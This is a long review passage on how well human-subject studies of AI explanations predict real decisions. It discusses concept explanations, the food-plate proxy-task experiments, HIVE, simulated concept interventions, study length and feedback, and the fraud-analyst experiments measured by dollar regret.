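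Merlin's users also had purposes that experiments like the sparrow study don't measure. Seven said they would use explanations to decide when to trust the app, but twice as many wanted to learn to identify birds themselves. Four wanted to know how to give the app better input. One of these four already avoided blurred photographs, chose side views and sometimes increased the contrast before uploading. Participants in the sparrow experiment could change the concepts but not the photograph, so they couldn't replace a bad picture with a better one.

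Birdwatchers also have more evidence than a photograph. Merlin can use the location and season, and some participants wanted its explanations to combine these with sound. Merlin returns a list of possible species, whereas the sparrow experiment gave people two. A bird study is not realistic, even for birdwatchers, if it leaves out most of what they do to identify a bird.

A study of birdwatchers using their own photographs would give Merlin's developers the right participants and the right domain. A hospital would still learn little from it about how doctors handle disputed signs, rare diseases or dangerous mistakes. Accepting a wrong answer may put a wrong entry in a birdwatcher's list of sightings, but in a hospital it may leave a patient without treatment. Kim and colleagues chose an everyday app because earlier studies of what users need from explanations had concentrated on medical decisions.

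## Do the tasks in these studies predict real decisions?

Even when a study has the right participants and the right kind of images, its task can be one that nobody does at work. Researchers who test concept explanations mostly set one of five tasks, and only one of the five involves making the actual decision that people make at work.

| Task | What it measures | What is still missing for a better decision |
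|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output, as for Ramaswamy, Fel and Geng and their colleagues | Whether people can anticipate the model | Knowing whether the output is right |
| Find the image that doesn't belong to a concept, as in Fel and colleagues' test of sub-concepts | Whether people see what a concept's images have in common | Knowing whether the model detected the concept correctly in a new case, and whether it matters there |
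| Rate or rank explanations by usefulness, as Finzel and colleagues' birders did | What people like, or think would help them | Deciding better with the explanation than without it |
| Judge whether a prediction is right | Whether people can tell good predictions from bad ones | Finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one |
| Make the decision with the model's help, as in Bogani and colleagues' studies | Team accuracy | Evidence that the explanation made the difference, and not the label or the person's own skill |

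Someone who can predict a model's output may still make poor decisions. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases and a user can predict every one of its outputs. If the user adopts them all, they will be right 80% of the time, the same as if they had copied the model's answers. To do better, they have to know which outputs are wrong, and a perfect score on the prediction task doesn't show that they do. Predicting outputs is useful to an auditor who wants to know how a model will treat an unusual case, but a doctor with a patient doesn't need to predict the output because they can read it.

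Judging whether a model's prediction is right is closer to making a real decision. When there are only two possible answers, the two tasks are equivalent, because rejecting one answer leaves the other. But Xu and colleagues' list has 445 skin diseases, so a physician who correctly rejects the model's diagnosis still has to choose among the other 444.

### Plates of food

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from a prediction task carry over to decisions. The researchers used 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI answered whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. Its answers were set in advance, with six wrong, so it was right 75% of the time.

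Each answer came with an explanation, which was either four photographs of plates that the AI supposedly classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had supposedly recognised. Buçinca and colleagues call the photographs inductive, because people have to generalise from examples, and the ingredient lists deductive, because people can reason from the ingredients to a conclusion. The ingredient list is close to a concept explanation because it names parts of the picture in ordinary words. It can also be wrong in the same way, as when it gave avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

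In an online experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people predicted what an AI would answer about 24 plates of food. They also saw the true fat content, so they didn't need to know anything about nutrition. Everyone saw example photographs for 12 of the plates and ingredient lists for the other 12. The researchers recruited 200 people on Mechanical Turk and kept 183, who took seven minutes on average.

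In the other online experiment, people judged the fat content themselves. Of 113 recruits, 102 remained. Eighteen worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation, again with 12 plates for each kind of explanation.

| | Predicting the AI's answer (183 people) | Deciding with explanations (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI with example photographs | 62% | 37% |
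| Trusted the AI with example photographs more | 58% | 35% |
| Average trust out of 5, examples / ingredients | 3.55 / 3.40 | 3.44 / 3.68 |
| Accuracy on the AI's mistakes, examples / ingredients | 40% / 41% | 63% / 48% |

Most people who predicted the AI's answers preferred the examples, while most people who made the decision themselves preferred the ingredient lists. The gap between the two groups (62% versus 37%) is about 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The people who made the decision preferred ingredient lists even though they were 15 percentage points more accurate with examples when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with examples (78%) and ingredients (81%).

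Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. People predicting the AI's answer had to work through the explanation, and 61% of them said the ingredient lists took more thought, so they preferred the easier kind. People who were deciding could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers suspect that many did so with the ingredient lists, and may even have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign that the AI was more competent. This fits the results, but neither experiment measured how closely people read the explanations.

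The results of the two tasks differ less on accuracy than on preferences. Predictions were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation (64%), and overall accuracy in the decision task did not differ significantly either. The prediction task therefore gave a fair idea of average performance, but it did not show the difference between the explanations when the AI was wrong. This is a serious limitation because explanations in high-stakes work are usually meant to help people catch the AI's mistakes.

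The two experiments differed in more than the task. Buçinca and colleagues recruited participants separately for each experiment and paid them $2 in one and $5 in the other. Only the people making predictions saw the true fat content, and the explanations in the decision task also stated what the AI recommended. Any of these differences could have contributed to the reversal.

In a third study, eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the examples and nine said they trusted them more, so they resembled the people who had predicted the AI's answers. If only 37% of people doing this task prefer examples, a group of 11 would include eight or more of them about 2% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made people examine explanations they would otherwise have skipped, though graduate students may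 also differ from Mechanical Turk workers. Thinking aloud is a standard way to test an interface and an obvious choice for studies with only a few experts. If Buçinca and colleagues are right, six radiologists thinking aloud in a study would look more careful than they are in their normal work.

### How far the nutrition result reaches

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments with almost the same set-up and report the same main results. The results are therefore less likely to be due to chance, but a repeat by the same team on the same topic doesn't show whether the reversal would happen with x-rays.

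One reason to be careful is that most participants had little knowledge to check the AI's answers against. Those who worked without the AI were right 46% of the time, no better than chance. A dietitian would know immediately what bacon on the ingredient list implies, and would see that there was none on the plate. Using the list would therefore take a dietitian much less effort, and if effort explains the reversal, the ranking might change again.

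People sometimes give higher ratings to explanations that also help them perform better. Among Furby and colleagues' Blackjack players, those who saw the accurate model's concepts rated its explanations slightly higher than those who saw only its recommendations (0.78 compared with 0.74), and they also made more of the right moves. With 13 people in each group, this is weak evidence against a general rule that people prefer the explanations that help them least.

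The nutrition experiments refute the assumption that if an explanation does better on a prediction task, it will also do better when people have to make decisions. They are only one clear counterexample, though, and don't show how often the assumption fails. A preference measured on a prediction task is therefore a reason to run a decision study, but it can't replace one.

### Four explanations and no labels

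People can also do well on a task without using the explanation. Someone who knows that the picture shows a husky doesn't need a heat map to reject "wolf". Kim, Meister and colleagues designed the tasks in *HIVE* (2022) to prevent this. They used bird species that most people can't identify, as well as everyday objects, and in most of their studies they hid the class names. Ramaswamy and colleagues later built their study of the number of concepts in an explanation on the same framework.

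Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies on Mechanical Turk with 50 people in each. In the agreement task, each person saw ten images, each with one prediction and its explanation, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. Half of the predictions were wrong. In the distinction task, people saw four explanations for the same image, each for a different class, and picked the one for the correct class. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The distinction task is harder to pass by intuition, because people have to compare four explanations rather than judge whether a single one looks plausible.

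They tested four methods, none of which uses named concepts. GradCAM and BagNet produce heat maps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are more like concept bottleneck models, because they base the prediction on recognisable parts. They match regions of the photograph to prototypes, which are small patches of training images, such as one bird's wing. The prototypes have no names, so the user has to work out what a region and its prototype are supposed to have in common.

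| Bird photographs | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: right predictions that people believed | 72% | 76% | 73% | 66% |
| Agreement: wrong predictions that people believed | 67% | 58% | 54% | 63% |
| Distinction: correct class chosen when the model was right | 71% | 46% | 55% | 34% |
| Distinction: correct class chosen when the model was wrong | 26% | 32% | Not tested | Not tested |

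People believed most of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust even wrong predictions. We can't tell from these results whether the explanations were responsible, because nobody did the agreement task without one. People who expect a computer to be right usually might have said "correct" just as often. That expectation would be reasonable, since the bird models were right on about 74% to 82% of test photographs, but in the agreement task they were right on only half. The gap between the two agreement rows is more informative. It is about 20 points for ProtoPNet, so its explanations did help people somewhat to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but only 3 points for ProtoTree.

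Results from *HIVE* suggest that predicting a model's output can be a poor proxy for spotting its mistakes. In the distinction studies of heat maps, people picked the class they thought was correct and also the class they thought the model had chosen. On birds that the model had got wrong, people who saw GradCAM's heat maps identified the model's choice 54% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing, but picked the correct class only 26% of the time. Their ability to predict the model's choice did not help them find its mistakes. This pattern was specific to GradCAM on birds. With BagNet, people were close to guessing on both questions (30% and 32%).

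The prototype methods got an easier test. Kim and colleagues had to simplify them heavily because pilot participants found them overwhelming. A ProtoTree model for birds has 511 decision points, and participants judged only the last two. For both prototype methods, the distinction task included only photographs that the model had classified correctly, so it can't show whether prototypes help people find the right species when the model is wrong. People's ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no relation to ProtoTree's own similarity scores (a correlation of 0.06). Explanations based on similarity are of little use to people who disagree with the model about what counts as similar.

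Even so, people wanted the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would switch to it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for identifying birds and 10.9 points for driving a car. So participants would have given up the most accuracy where mistakes are most dangerous, for explanations that had seldom helped them spot a mistake. The question was hypothetical and they had nothing at risk, but their answers still show that asking people only what they prefer would be misleading.

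*HIVE* gave up realism to gain experimental control. A birdwatcher or a doctor sees the name of the predicted class and applies their own knowledge to it, but Kim and colleagues prevented participants from doing either. They acknowledge that their set-up is far from real use, and say the ideal study would involve domain experts or the users of a real application.

### Corrections with nobody making them

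The standard test of concept interventions involves no people. A program runs the concept bottleneck model on a test image, replaces one predicted concept with its true value from the dataset, recomputes the label and records the error. It then replaces the remaining concepts one at a time, recording the error after each. The resulting curve shows how the error falls as the number of corrections rises.

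Koh and colleagues introduced this test for their models. On the knee x-rays, replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in predicted severity from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. On the birds, the program replaced related concepts together, such as all the possible wing colours, and a large gain required several of these group replacements.

Koh and colleagues took some care to make their tests realistic. The program did not change a bird's concept if that part of the bird was not visible. The "true" values for the x-rays came mostly from a single radiologist, so they represent what one expert could supply. But Koh and colleagues describe the bird results as "still optimistic", because they assume that experts never misidentify a concept. They also say it would take more careful studies with people to show that a radiologist and a model do better together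 than apart.

Later research often ran the same test without people. This version is cheap, produces the same result every time, and allows a fair comparison between two models. It predicts what a user will achieve only if that user notices the model's errors, knows the correct values and takes the trouble to enter them.

### Spotting the error

Unlike a program that replaces every concept, a user who wants to save time has to look for mistakes. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that the order in which concepts are corrected matters a great deal. On the CUB birds, halving the model's error took 43 corrections when a program chose the concepts at random, but only 12 when it started with those the model was least certain about, meaning those with values closest to 0.5.

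Starting with the model's worst concept errors worked exceptionally well on every dataset. But Shin and colleagues point out that users can't do this in practice, because finding the worst errors requires already knowing the true concept values.

Ranking concepts by the model's uncertainty is practical, since an interface could highlight the uncertain ones, but it can't help with confident mistakes. If the encoder gives "striped chest" a value of 0.98 on a bird with a plain chest, the concept goes to the bottom of the list, and only a user who looks at the chest anyway will catch the mistake. In Bogani and colleagues' studies, where nothing was highlighted, people changed only a fifth to a third of the wrong concepts.

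### Knowing the right value

*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) examined what people know about the concepts they would have to correct. Each of 89 people recruited on Prolific described two CUB photographs using all 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. For each group, they selected every option they thought plausible and dragged a bar to show how probable it was. About half of the photographs were ones that the models typically got wrong, where a user's help would be most valuable.

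Most people's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that things they called 70% likely were true about 70% of the time. Collins and colleagues warn that this result overstates people's calibration, because it was easy to be right by giving zero to rare options such as purple. Some people were poorly calibrated, and on average people gave too little probability to unlikely options and too much to likely ones, often rounding to 0 or 100. The benchmark's labels described species rather than individual birds, so some of these "errors" may be accurate descriptions of an unusual bird.

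When Collins and colleagues gave these answers to models as corrections, some changed the predicted species from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Sometimes the part in question wasn't visible, and they note that even an expert can't give the true value in that case.

A simple calculation shows how much the standard test depends on this assumption. Let e be the share of concept values that the encoder gets wrong and a the share that the user gets right. If the user checks a concept and sets it to what they believe, the final value is the user's, whatever the encoder had predicted. The error rate on the checked concepts therefore changes from e to 1 − a, and checking improves the concepts only if

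a > 1 − e

Koh and colleagues' bird models got about 3.4% of concept values wrong, or roughly 4 out of 112. To improve on that across the whole list, a user would have to be right more than 96.6% of the time. Someone who was right 90% of the time and set all 112 values would leave about 11 wrong instead of 4. The simulated user is always right, so this problem never arises in the simulation.

The calculation is more favorable for concepts the model is unsure about. If the model is close to guessing on a concept, e is nearly 50%, and a user who is right 90% of the time will help a lot. Directing people to uncertain concepts would therefore save time and keep them from changing the many values they are more likely to make worse than better.

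Users may also want to say that they don't know. The sliders in Furby and colleagues' studies allow a value of 0.5, while an on/off switch, like the one for the sparrows, forces a guess. Even when people can express uncertainty, models trained on definite labels handle it badly. In Collins and colleagues' simulations, even a little uncertainty in the corrections significantly reduced their benefit. Training on uncertain labels recovered part of the loss, unless the labels were too uncertain. CUB's original annotators could mark an answer as "probably" right, and the models' accuracy also depended, sometimes dramatically, on which number the researchers substituted for that word.

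### Taking the trouble

Shin and colleagues include effort in their analysis as a cost. If running the encoder takes time τ_g, running the predictor takes τ_f and correcting one concept takes τ_i, a prediction with n corrections costs

τ_g + τ_f + nτ_i

when the concepts come in random order or by uncertainty. Some other ways of choosing concepts require more runs of the predictor, but Shin and colleagues expect the expert's time to cost far more than a run of the network in practice. If a correction takes five seconds, to invent a figure, the 12 that halve the error on a bird photograph take a minute and the 43 in random order take more than three and a half. Few clinics could spend three and a half minutes per image on that.

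Real users can stop whenever they like, and about a third of the people who could change concepts in Bogani and colleagues' studies never changed any. Collins and colleagues saw a milder version of this, even though they paid participants to describe every concept. When several options were possible, participants tended to give a probability to only a few, probably to save effort. Buçinca and colleagues' account of the ingredient lists also relies on people's tendency to save effort. A curve that keeps falling up to the twentieth correction is little help in predicting the results for a user who makes only two.

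### The same test with real corrections

Furby and colleagues repeated Koh and colleagues' test with the changes that doctors and Blackjack players in their own study had actually made. The doctors' changes left the model's accuracy about the same or slightly lower. With the players' changes, accuracy fell for the accurate model and rose or stayed the same for the weaker one.

The players' results are roughly what the inequality above predicts. The accurate model got 99.8% of its concepts right in testing, so players had almost no errors to fix and could easily make correct concepts wrong. The weaker model got 96.4% right, which left more errors to fix. But 73 of the 84 changes to the accurate model were adjustments rather than error corrections, so the fall in accuracy doesn't mean that the players misread their cards. It exposes another assumption of the standard test, that people change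 concepts only to correct them.

A model that does well in the standard test may also be more vulnerable to its users' mistakes. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that when a model's label depends more strongly on its concepts, correct interventions improve its accuracy more and incorrect ones reduce it more. Because the standard test sets concepts only to their true values, it measures only the improvement. A developer who uses it to choose between two models could pick the one that would lose more accuracy when a hurried or mistaken user intervenes.

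### Two groups that every decision study needs

Asking people to make the real decision doesn't by itself show that an explanation helped them. Their accuracy with concepts has to be compared with something, and two comparisons are necessary. Call accuracy with no support N, accuracy with only the model's label L, and accuracy with the label and concepts C. Then

C − N = (L − N) + (C − L)

The left side is the benefit of the whole system. On the right, L − N is the benefit of the advice, and C − L is what the explanation adds to it.

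Buçinca and colleagues had both comparison groups. Their participants scored 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendation and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. The recommendation accounted for 22 of the 28 percentage points gained, and the explanations added 6. Without the label-only group, readers could have credited the explanations with all 28. The trial with five anaesthetists had no label-only group.

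A study that leaves out the group with no support can also miss that the system makes people less accurate. Suppose doctors get 85% of cases right alone, 78% with the model's label, and 82% with the label and concepts. A study that compared only the two kinds of help would correctly report that concepts improve accuracy by 4 percentage points, but the doctors would be more accurate without the system. The risk is greatest for experts, because they are the most accurate without help. Furby and colleagues' dermatology study had neither a group with no support nor a group that saw only the label.

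The comparison with unaided decisions also has to be fair. Furby and colleagues' Blackjack players worked without the model only in their first game, so some of their later improvement could come from practice. Bogani and colleagues' experiments avoided this problem by including a separate group that never saw the model. Varying the order also avoids it.

Comparison groups also have to be large enough. Buçinca and colleagues put 65 people in the group with explanations but only 19 in the label-only group. They report the 6-point benefit of explanations as significant (p = 0.02), but the degrees of freedom show that their analysis treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. The smallest difference that groups of 19 and 65 can reliably detect is about 0.73 standard deviations. That is nearly 7 points even if everyone is equally skilled and scores vary only by luck over the 24 questions.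 The 6-point benefit of explanations is therefore uncertain, although the 22-point benefit of the recommendation alone is well beyond doubt.

Studies can also compare people's scores with the model's own accuracy, which can be measured without participants. In the nutrition experiment, anyone who copied every AI recommendation would have scored 75%. People who saw explanations as well as recommendations scored 74%, so on average their judgement did not improve on the AI's recommendations.

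## What do short, low-stakes sessions miss?

Even a decision study with the right comparison groups usually records only people's first few minutes with a model. Participants were paid $1.40 for 5 to 8 minutes in Fel and colleagues' study and £1.30 for ten items in Bogani and colleagues' studies. Sessions in Furby and colleagues' studies consisted of ten images or 15 games of Blackjack. A dermatologist who used a model on 20 patients a day would see ten cases in the first half-day and 2,000 in about five months.

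By then, the dermatologist might understand the model far better than any participant did, or might have stopped reading its concepts. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that followed users of concept explanations over weeks or months. Such studies may still exist, since the search used only two queries, one on concept explanations and one on explanations in general, and did not cover medical or psychology databases. Most of the evidence below on longer use concerns other kinds of AI help.

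### Learning what the concepts do

Users of the sparrow model could learn how much each of its six concepts matters by changing that concept and watching the label, but they got little practice. People who could change concepts made an average of 9.6 changes over the ten birds. A third of them never made any, and the rest averaged about 15, or two or three per concept. For the emails, those who made changes averaged about 11, or fewer than two per concept. Many changes also teach the user little about what would alter the label, since only 14 of the 93 changes made by doctors in Furby and colleagues' study altered the label.

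If people use concepts better once they know which ones matter, short studies understate the benefit of concept explanations. Furby and colleagues conclude that people need several interactions to understand how a model reaches its decisions.

The closest study to a multi-session test of concept explanations is *X-ToM* (2019), though its explanations reveal parts of a blurred image and don't use named concepts. *X-ToM* measured the "reliance" of eight people after every session. A follow-up, *CX-ToM* (2021), defines reliance as how accurately people can predict the model's results, not whether they follow its advice. The model used three processes to recognise what was in an image. Reliance took 2.5 sessions to improve significantly for one process and 4.5 sessions for the other two.

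This supports the idea that understanding takes time, but eight people are too few to show when it begins. In such a small group, only a large improvement is statistically significant, so people may have started learning well before their improvement reached that level. In a separate experiment with 120 people, those who saw X-ToM's explanations predicted the model's results significantly better than those who saw only its answers.

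Learning can also shrink an explanation's advantage, because people without the explanation learn too. In one sitting, Fel and colleagues gave people three short training rounds, which they call "sessions" in their results table, and tested them after each one. The table below shows how often people predicted the classifier's output correctly in two of the three scenarios.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
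|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves, no explanations | 70% | 77% | 79% |
| Leaves, CRAFT's concepts | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Huskies and wolves, no explanations | 56% | 66% | 63% |
| Huskies and wolves, CRAFT's concepts | 91% | 97% | 96% |

For the leaves, CRAFT's advantage fell from 16 percentage points to 7 in a few minutes, because the people without explanations were catching up. A longer study might have found that the concepts made people learn faster without making them better in the end. Chance could account for some of the drop, since the CRAFT group had only about 30 people and each round tested seven photographs. For the huskies and wolves, the advantage stayed above 30 points.

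### What people keep afterwards

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) measured how well people played Connect 4 and Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, before and after seeing concept explanations. The concepts describe what a move achieves, as in "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance".

Novices recruited on Mechanical Turk played two practice games and then three scored games. They then watched a well-trained AI agent play three games of Connect 4 or one of Lunar Lander, with one kind of explanation or none. Afterward, they played three more scored games without help. The study took 20 minutes on average and paid $5. The table shows how much the average score per move changed.

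| What people saw while watching | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The move only | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The move and numerical values for all possible moves | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Concepts defined by experts | +0.26 | Not tested |
| Concepts chosen by the researchers' model | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| The model's concepts, filtered and grouped | Not tested | +0.16 |

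In Connect 4, the model's concepts raised scores by about 0.25 compared with no explanation, or roughly 1.2 standard deviations, which groups of 15 were large enough to detect. In Lunar Lander, the same kind of explanation had no effect. Almost every move slows the spacecraft or reduces its tilt, so players saw the same concepts over and over. Scores improved significantly only when the researchers both kept just the concepts critical at that moment and combined repeated steps into one explanation.

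However, the scoring favoured the concept explanations. In Connect 4, players earned 1 point for taking the centre, 1 for three in a row, 5 for blocking a win and 10 for winning. These are the same concepts the explanations named. Players could therefore raise their scores by making the kinds of moves they had just heard about, even if they won no more games.

Bogani and colleagues consider the study more informative about training than about decision support, because people had no help during the scored games. It shows that the benefit can outlast the explanations, which a comparison of people working with and without help would miss. But people played the final games immediately after watching the agent, so we don't know whether they would still have played better a week later. Lasting effects can also be harmful. In Spitzer and colleagues' architecture study, wrong explanations left people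 worse at the task when they worked alone.

Asking people whether they have learned is a poor substitute for testing them. In both games, participants in every group tended to agree that their play had improved, even those who saw no explanation and whose scores fell slightly.

### When the novelty wears off

Users pay more attention to a new tool in its first ten minutes than in its tenth week, so short studies may overstate the benefit of concepts. Suppose a model is wrong in 20% of cases, and users catch 60% of its mistakes when they read the concepts but 30% when they don't. If reading the concepts doesn't affect how often users accept correct labels, users who always read them will be 6 percentage points more accurate than users who never do. For users who read them in only one case out of five, the benefit falls to 1.2 points. These numbers are invented, but they show how a real benefit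 could almost disappear as users read the concepts less often, even if the model stays the same.

Furby and colleagues found that people changed fewer concepts as their sessions went on. Among the Blackjack players, changes declined when the model had the concepts right, but stayed at about two per move when it had them wrong. Furby and colleagues think people explored at first and then learned to make changes only where necessary. They acknowledge that fading novelty could explain part of the decline, but argue that boredom should have reduced changes in both cases.

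This argument works well for the Blackjack players, although the evidence covers only 14 games with the model. The doctors' results are harder to interpret. The six who had saliency maps made fewer changes over time, but they made only 11 in total. Among the other six, the number of changes fell and then recovered.

Research on AI explanations in general suggests one reason attention might fade. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion and its explanation. An exploratory analysis found that how closely they looked at an explanation depended on how surprising it was. If this also held over months, people would look less as the model became familiar. They would be least likely to look when they and the model had made the same mistake, because nothing on the screen would surprise them.

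Dropout makes studies of longer use harder to interpret. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) asked 28 physicians to rate an AI assistant in a diary over five days. The average rating for time saved was 4.26 on the first day and 4.33 on the fifth, but the number of physicians making entries fell from 27 to 12. Physicians who found the assistant useless may have been more likely to stop, which would keep the average high. The test for a trend used only the ten who completed all five days, so it could have detected only a large change.

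People's attitudes to AI and their dependence on it can also move in different directions. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while both their positive and negative attitudes to it weakened. These self-reports concern AI use in general, but they give reason to doubt that a trust questionnaire after a ten-bird task can predict how much someone will rely on a model a year later.

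### Finding out who was right

Bogani and colleagues withheld feedback, which limits learning from one item to the next. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it also keeps participants from discovering which of the model's concepts are unreliable. The studies may therefore understate the benefit of concepts in workplaces where people eventually learn the right answers.

Even with the right answers, participants in a ten-item study would have learned little about how reliable a model is. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model is right 80% or 90% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a one in three chance of making no mistakes in ten cases, and one that is right 80% of the time still has about a one in nine chance. The user would need the right answers for about 107 cases to have an 80% chance of ruling out the lower figure when the higher one is true.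 Learning how reliable each concept is would take even longer if some concepts seldom appear. A professional could collect that much experience in a week or two.

Other studies give more feedback than many jobs do. The Blackjack players in Furby and colleagues' study could follow their score, although luck made it an unreliable guide to whether a particular move was right. A study with fast feedback may overstate how quickly people would learn to use concepts in a job where feedback comes late or never.

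Feedback at work can also mislead because it is selective. Doctors get laboratory results only for the moles they remove, so a doctor could see many of the model's false alarms but few of the melanomas it missed, and gradually conclude that it is too cautious. A study with no feedback or with complete feedback would not show this.

### Time, interruptions and consequences

In Bogani and colleagues' studies, about 90 people in each condition competed for five bonuses of £5, an average of 28p per person. The bonus gave participants a reason to try, but not in the way that responsibility for a patient does. Missing a phishing email had no worse consequences for them than raising a false alarm, and they didn't have to justify their answers afterwards.

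The bonus also encouraged participants to overrule the model when it was wrong. Anyone who copied all its labels scored eight out of ten, which was unlikely to win. Judging by the average accuracy of people who could change concepts in the bird study, about a dozen of the 86 would have got all ten right. An employee who has to explain every departure from a system's advice might overrule it less often than the participants did. But a doctor who is personally responsible for a diagnosis might check the concepts more carefully than someone earning £1.30. The lack of accountability could therefore bias the results in either direction.

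Leaving out time pressure is more likely to make short studies overstate the benefit, because concepts take time to check. Workers in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study took 46.2 seconds per photograph to mark 32 concepts, but only 11.6 seconds with example-based explanations. Unlike those workers, a radiologist with a full list of patients could skip most of the concepts. The study did not vary the time available, so it shows how long checking takes but not what people would do in a hurry.

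Explanations may work better under pressure if people can see the model's mistakes at a glance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), an AI's wrong answers to a maze sometimes went through a wall. People accepted fewer of these answers when the explanation made the mistake more obvious, for instance by highlighting it in blue. The study didn't use concept explanations or test how people cope with a deadline. But it suggests that a wrong concept should be easy to spot without working through a list.

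A longer session doesn't by itself make a study more like real work. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) tested a tool for exploring a network's concepts in sessions that averaged 86 minutes. The ten participants, nine of them graduate students in computer science, used a 30-inch monitor in a quiet office "with no distractions". Such conditions are good for finding faults in an interface, but results from them don't show whether a clinician could check six concepts while answering a nurse's question.

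Researchers can test a system in a workplace instead of simulating these pressures. *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms* (2022) describes a plan for such a study, though with saliency maps rather than concepts. Technicians in six clinics would use a system that flags poor recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers would compare three conditions and count how often technicians repeated an exam after a warning. Repeating an exam takes the technician's and the patient's time, so the study would measure a decision that has consequences. The researchers planned to follow the technicians over time because a single measurement could not show whether the system was worth adding to daily work.

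## What changed when studies moved closer to real work?

The most direct way to find out whether realism matters is to repeat an experiment in a more realistic setting, as researchers have done with explanations for fraud detection. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations helped three professional fraud analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same analysts, retailer and types of explanation, but in conditions closer to the analysts' normal work. Both experiments reach the application-grounded level of evaluation, and four researchers worked on both.

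### Three analysts and an online retailer

The retailer's model gives every transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves transactions below 500 and declines those above 617. The analysts mostly review those in between, where the model's predictions are least certain. They look at details such as the addresses, items bought, device and card history before deciding whether to approve the payment.

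The explanations were feature attributions, which list the inputs that contributed most to a score. Each showed six inputs, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. Three widely used methods produced the lists. LIME varies a transaction's details slightly and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter use the structure of the model, which consists of many decision trees, to divide the score among the inputs.

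In the 2021 experiment, half of the transactions were fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 transactions from the data alone, then 200 with the model's score as well, and finally 300 with each kind of explanation added. Their accuracy was 62% with the data alone, 51% with the score, which is about the same as guessing, and between 57% and 60% with explanations. Jesus and colleagues concluded that analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the data, and that explanations recovered some of the accuracy lost when the score was added.

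Jesus and colleagues say explicitly that this recovery was not statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level they used. Amarasinghe and colleagues, however, write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a significant increase in accuracy to the explanations.

### Making the experiment more like the job

Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the actual fraud rate among reviewed transactions, about 15%. They also let analysts escalate a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they can at work. That colleague would normally investigate further or phone the customer, so the researchers assumed that every escalation took ten minutes and ended in the right decision.

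The researchers increased the sample to 500 transactions per condition and added two placebo conditions. In one, the explanation listed six inputs chosen at random, and in the other it listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the transaction time or the last two digits of an internet address. If analysts did equally well with these, the content of the real explanations could not be what helped them. After every decision, the analysts rated their confidence and the information they had, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

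The change to the outcome measure was just as important. Accuracy ignores the size of an order as well as the different costs of the two kinds of mistake. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. With the values they chose, it comes to

regret = (0.8 × D + 3 × F) / (4 × L)

D is the value of the legitimate transactions that analysts declined, F is the value of the frauds they approved, and L is the value of all the legitimate transactions. The 4 stands for the sale itself plus three times its value in future purchases. A wrongly declined customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the sale and a 10% chance of never returning, which costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the value. An approved fraud costs three times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, refunds the cardholder, pays fees and may attract more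 fraud. (The paper gives this weight as −3 but adds it in the formula, where it should subtract it.)

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 transactions of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. If she declines 10 legitimate ones and misses 7 frauds, she is 83% accurate and loses 8.5% of the possible revenue. If she approves everything, her accuracy rises to 85%, but her losses rise to 13.2%. At a realistic fraud rate, an analyst could therefore score higher on accuracy by not checking for fraud at all.

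### What the more realistic experiment found

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, repeat | Time, 2021 | Time, repeat | Regret, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 77% | 60 s | 79 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51% | 82% | 45 s | 51 s | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 59% | 83% | 50 s | 58 s | 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 57% | 81% | 43 s | 66 s | 10.0% |
| With TreeSHAP | 60% | 82% | 46 s | 67 s | 9.7% |
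| With random inputs | Not tested | 83% | Not tested | 56 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant details | Not tested | 81% | Not tested | 62 s | 9.7% |

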